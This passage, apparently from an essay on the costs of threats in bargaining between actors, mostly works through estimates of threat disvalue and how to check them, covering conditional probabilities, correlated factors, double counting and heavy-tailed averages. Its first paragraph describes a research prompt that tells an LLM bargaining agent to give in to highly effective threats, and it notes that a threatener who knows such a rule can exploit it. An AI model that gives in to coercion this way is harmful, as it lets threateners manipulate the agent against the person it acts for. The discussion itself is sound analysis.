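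People also may not want their AI systems to refuse threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a baseline prompt instructing a language model that acts for someone who may be under threat. The model must never give in to empty, impossible or trivial threats, but must always give in to highly effective ones. This seems sensible for a single encounter, but a threatener who knew about the instruction would know what kind of threat to make.

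If no threats would occur without compromise, e in the pessimistic scenario has to fall by about 60% for compromise to be worthwhile at k = 10, and by 96% at k = 100. So even if capable parties avoided nine out of ten threats that they would otherwise have carried out, compromise would still be a mistake on a view that gives great weight to bads.

A third response is to distrust the multiplication altogether. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay describes its inputs as noisy and arbitrary. It estimates that a dollar spent on promoting compromise prevents about 150 days of suffering. But changing the probability that people today can influence such a vast future from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵ raises the result to about 40,000 years of suffering per dollar. The essay relies more on broader reasons for cooperation, such as leaving later generations better able to handle problems that nobody can foresee.

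This is a good reason not to quote any single value of e as a forecast. But deciding whether compromise is worthwhile requires only knowing which side of a threshold e is on. The cautious value of 0.001% is below every threshold in the table for s = 1%. The pessimistic value of 2.25% is below three of the nine, those for g = 90% with k at 1 or 10 and for g = 10% with k at 1. For these three, both values give the same answer even though they differ more than a thousandfold. For the other six, the objection stands, and the inputs can't settle the question.

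### How to check an estimate

Each probability in a chain should assume that everything earlier in the chain has happened. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay does this explicitly, multiplying a 40% chance that humanity avoids extinction from causes other than AI over the next few centuries by a 20% chance that humanity develops strong AI if it avoids such extinction, which gives 8%. If the 20% had already allowed for extinction, multiplying by 40% would have made the result too low. The same mistake is easy to make with threats, for example if someone finds that threateners carry out 25% of all threats and multiplies this by a 50% chance that the target refuses. The 25% is already a share of all threats, including those that targets obeyed, so the result of 12.5% is half what it should be.

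A long chain can also underestimate the total because it follows only one path. According to the essay, most of the expected effect of promoting compromise probably comes from paths it ignores. A full estimate of e would add up threats between human groups, between AI systems, and between civilisations that began on different planets, without double-counting.

When factors are correlated, their product should be averaged, rather than each factor separately. The pessimistic scenario uses an average of five threats and an average execution rate of 50%. Suppose the number of threats is equally likely to be one or nine, and the execution rate is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the higher number goes with the higher rate, perhaps because binding commitments encourage both, e is 3.7% instead of 2.25%. If the higher number goes with the lower rate, perhaps because threateners are bolder when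 targets usually give in, e is only 0.8%. A correlation between k and e can matter just as much. A correlation between g and e usually matters less, because it affects only the good that the threatened resources would have done.

Double counting can bias the comparison for or against compromise. Comparing the total e with a value of s that ignores threats attributes harm to compromise that would have happened anyway. If s has already been lowered to allow for the threats that would happen without a deal, counting only the additional threats adjusts for the same harm twice, in compromise's favour.

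The last thing to look for is an average that depends on rare extremes. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* puts the number of future lives somewhere between 10²³ and 10⁵⁴, with every factor of ten equally likely. The average is 1.4 × 10⁵², but there is a 94% chance that the true number is lower. About 90% of the average comes from numbers above 10⁵³, which have a probability of only 3%.

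An estimate of e can have the same shape. If e is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between a millionth of 1% and 10%, its average is 0.6%, about 200 times the median. Lowering the bottom of the range 10,000-fold reduces the average only to 0.4%. Keeping the original bottom but raising the top to 100% increases the average to 5.4%, enough to change the verdict on many compromises. Anyone who offers an average for e should therefore be able to explain why they chose that upper limit and how likely the worst cases are.
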